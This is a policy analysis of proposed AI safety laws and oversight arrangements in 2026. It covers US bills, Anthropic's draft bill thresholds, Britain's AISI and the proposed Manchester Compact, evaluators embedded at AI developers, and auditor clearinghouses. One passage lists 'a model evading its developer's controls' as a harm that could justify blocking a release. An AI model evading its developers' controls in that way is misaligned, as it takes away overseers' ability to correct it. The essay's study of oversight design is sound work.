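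### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this standard relies on judgement rather than measurement, which leaves an official to decide under pressure what evidence is enough.

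Anthropic has proposed a much more exact test in a draft bill that Politico obtained. In October, the company confirmed that it had been showing the bill to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

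The word "imminent" would cause more trouble than the numerical thresholds. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, they could easily foresee more than 50 deaths. But the developer could argue that no harm is imminent until officials identify someone who intends to grow the pathogen, and by then the model might have been on sale for months. The break-ins of summer 2026 would be even harder to fit into the definition, because nobody has shown that they came close to causing $1 billion in damage.

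Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. That is plausible if the new test replaced existing powers, since the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June without having to meet any such test. Anthropic replies that these are sensible policies it has promoted since June. A company that has lost a flagship product to an unexplained order has a legitimate interest in a written limit on such orders. A better limit would depend on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, which testers can measure, instead of how soon someone will misuse it.

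State law may settle some of these questions first, because none of the three bills would override stronger state rules. In November California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Bureau of AI reports that the state had also recently enacted two laws, one creating independent verification organisations and the other a public register of AI auditors. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

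### Who would do the testing?

Supporters of independent verifiers argue that a market can keep up with AI better than a government can. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, praised the July FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" instead of detailed rules that Congress writes once and does not update.

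Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no market for private testing exists yet. The advocacy group proposes that the government do the testing at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology also leans towards government testing, arguing that there are only about five frontier developers and that official testers could be both faster and more independent.

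METR has placed six evaluators at Anthropic. Placing even that many in each of the five companies would take 30 people, almost as many as the 34 testers 이데일리 counted at the American centre. The centre would therefore need to be much larger before the SAFE AI Act's duties began, which is the best argument for some of the 18-month delay. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that any rule requiring testing before release binds companies only as far as the agency can keep up with their models.

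An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would have made testing at the Energy Department compulsory for developers above a set amount of compute, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department is better equipped, with the country's largest public computers and nuclear weapons expertise in its laboratories. But closed models run on their developers' machines during a test, so testing the leading American models is limited by a shortage of people, not computers.

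### Britain's plan to start with other countries

British ministers face pressure at home to legislate. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, the month AISI lost early access to new American models. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

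The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the four-page letter the next day. Publication puts some pressure on a government to respond to its own experts, but AISI has no legal power to make a government follow their advice.

Also on 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

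The G20 is a sensible place to try this, because its members include the United States and China, whose companies make almost all the leading models. An agreement with Washington could also prevent a repeat of the September dispute, which a British law alone might not. But the G20 works by consensus, and governments that dislike an obligation usually weaken it. Its declarations are also not legally binding, so unless the Compact took a different form, a company could refuse an "independent check" without breaking any law.

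If ministers wait until the Compact is complete to start on a bill, it will probably not be in force before 2028. They could avoid much of that delay with a short bill that gives AISI a legal basis and a right to information, and leave licences and product rules for later. It would not contradict anything Burnham wants from other countries. He could also cite it in the negotiations, since without it Britain would be asking the G20 for independent checks that British companies can legally refuse.

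### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Britain's AISI tests models but cannot punish developers, while the European AI Office can do both. The SAFE AI Act would make the American centre, which now resembles AISI, more like the European office.

People who would keep testing separate from enforcement expect engineers to be more open with a tester who cannot fine them. They also worry that an agency that has blocked a model because of a test has a reason to defend that test, even when new research suggests it was wrong. The Federation of American Scientists raises a related concern about the National Security Agency's review of models' hacking skills. It proposes an approach based on FedRAMP, an American programme for government purchases of cloud services, in which outside assessors check a product's security and federal agencies decide whether to use it.

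The case for having one body both test and regulate is that it can act on what its testers find, whereas a separate tester is easy to ignore.

U.S. aviation has separated investigation from regulation for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, certifies aircraft and imposes fines. The NTSB was originally part of the Transportation Department, where the FAA remains, but Congress made it fully independent in 1975. It can therefore blame the FAA for a crash, and it sometimes does.

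Independence has not always brought quick action. In July 1996 an explosion in a fuel tank destroyed TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people. That December, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The FAA issued its main rule in 2008, after years of research and arguments over cost. A finding about an AI model would be worthless after a delay of almost twelve years.

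The argument about candour is stronger. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate aviation, took over the reports in 1976. It removes the names before sharing the lessons, and it has received more than two million reports. NASA's separation from the regulator was only part of the attraction. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, which would have given pilots little reason to report if they had not feared the FAA's penalties.

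The revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Companies would report more near misses if regulators fined them for hiding one, but engineers would have a reason not to write down a near miss if the company were fined for the near miss itself.

The comparison with crash investigators has limits, because they arrive after an accident, when the public wants answers, and can take a year or more. Testing a model before release is closer to certifying a new aircraft, which the FAA has the legal power to refuse. Certification can still fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work and relied on the company to flag problems. It did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

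On this evidence, keeping the tester separate from the regulator is worthwhile for incident reports and research, provided that the tester has more authority than AISI does now. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and the transportation secretary has 90 days to respond formally to each recommendation. Parliament could let AISI demand evidence and require formal responses without letting it fine anyone, although responses to findings about unreleased models would have to be due within days. A regulator should decide whether to block a release, and it needs enough testers of its own to know when a developer's evidence is weak.

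### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. The six can learn about a model while Anthropic is still building it, whereas METR had only 10 business days for its earlier review of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators.

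The companies kept different rights over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's four assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. An evaluator can refuse to delay, but may find that awkward if it hopes to keep its role.

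Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks, but this overstates METR's power. The law requires banks to admit examiners, and the examiners' agency can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has neither of these legal powers, though it can publish its reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require them at every company. A voluntary scheme attracts the companies most willing to be watched. According to Bureau of AI, the revised FRONTIER Act would guarantee independent verifiers embedded access. This would make the companies' voluntary experiment mandatory. The White House's AI task force, SI Force, has also told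 developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but Congress has passed no law requiring them to.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract does not make that developer's safety claims credible. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This condition would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a developer could still choose a more lenient firm next time.

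The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, help new audit firms enter the market and assign an auditor to each job. The closest existing body is probably the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. It registers and inspects audit firms, but companies still choose which one to hire.

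There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, assignment alone may not explain the whole effect. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a month of tests on an AI model.

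A clearinghouse would struggle at first to find enough auditors. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and only a few other firms could do the job. Assigning auditors neutrally means little if the clearinghouse has to choose from the same three or four firms every time. New firms would help, but they would need time and access to models before they could find anything an established firm had missed.

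The Federation of American Scientists prefers to have the government oversee private auditors, partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent of politics. This concern is reasonable for the testing centre at NIST, which has changed its name and priorities under the current administration. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted lenient audits could try to influence the officials who assigned them.

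### When a developer refuses

Suppose a developer will not give testers a version of its new model with the safeguards off.

| Route | What could happen next |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers could tell the regulator, which could seek a penalty or block a model it considered dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The government could withhold approval, and the developer could not lawfully release the model |
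| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary could block release, and the developer could face civil penalties |
| Manchester Compact | Other governments could complain |
| Embedded evaluators | They could publish the refusal, subject to any redactions, or leave |
| Clearinghouse | The developer would go without an accredited audit, which customers and insurers might notice |

An outright refusal to give testers access is easy to see, but a developer is more likely to give them less than they need, such as five days instead of a month or a version with only some of the safeguards off. Embedded evaluators are best placed to notice this because they can see what the company's own staff are using. Licensing is the best response because officials can leave an application undecided until the developer provides the missing access, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

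That advantage depends on verifiers admitting when they have seen too little evidence. A verifier paid by the developer has a reason to certify the model anyway. The MONITOR Act would therefore work better if a clearinghouse assigned and paid the auditors.

None of these routes does much about a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and ignores US government requests. An American regulator could ban companies from selling services based on the model, but people would keep the copies they had downloaded.
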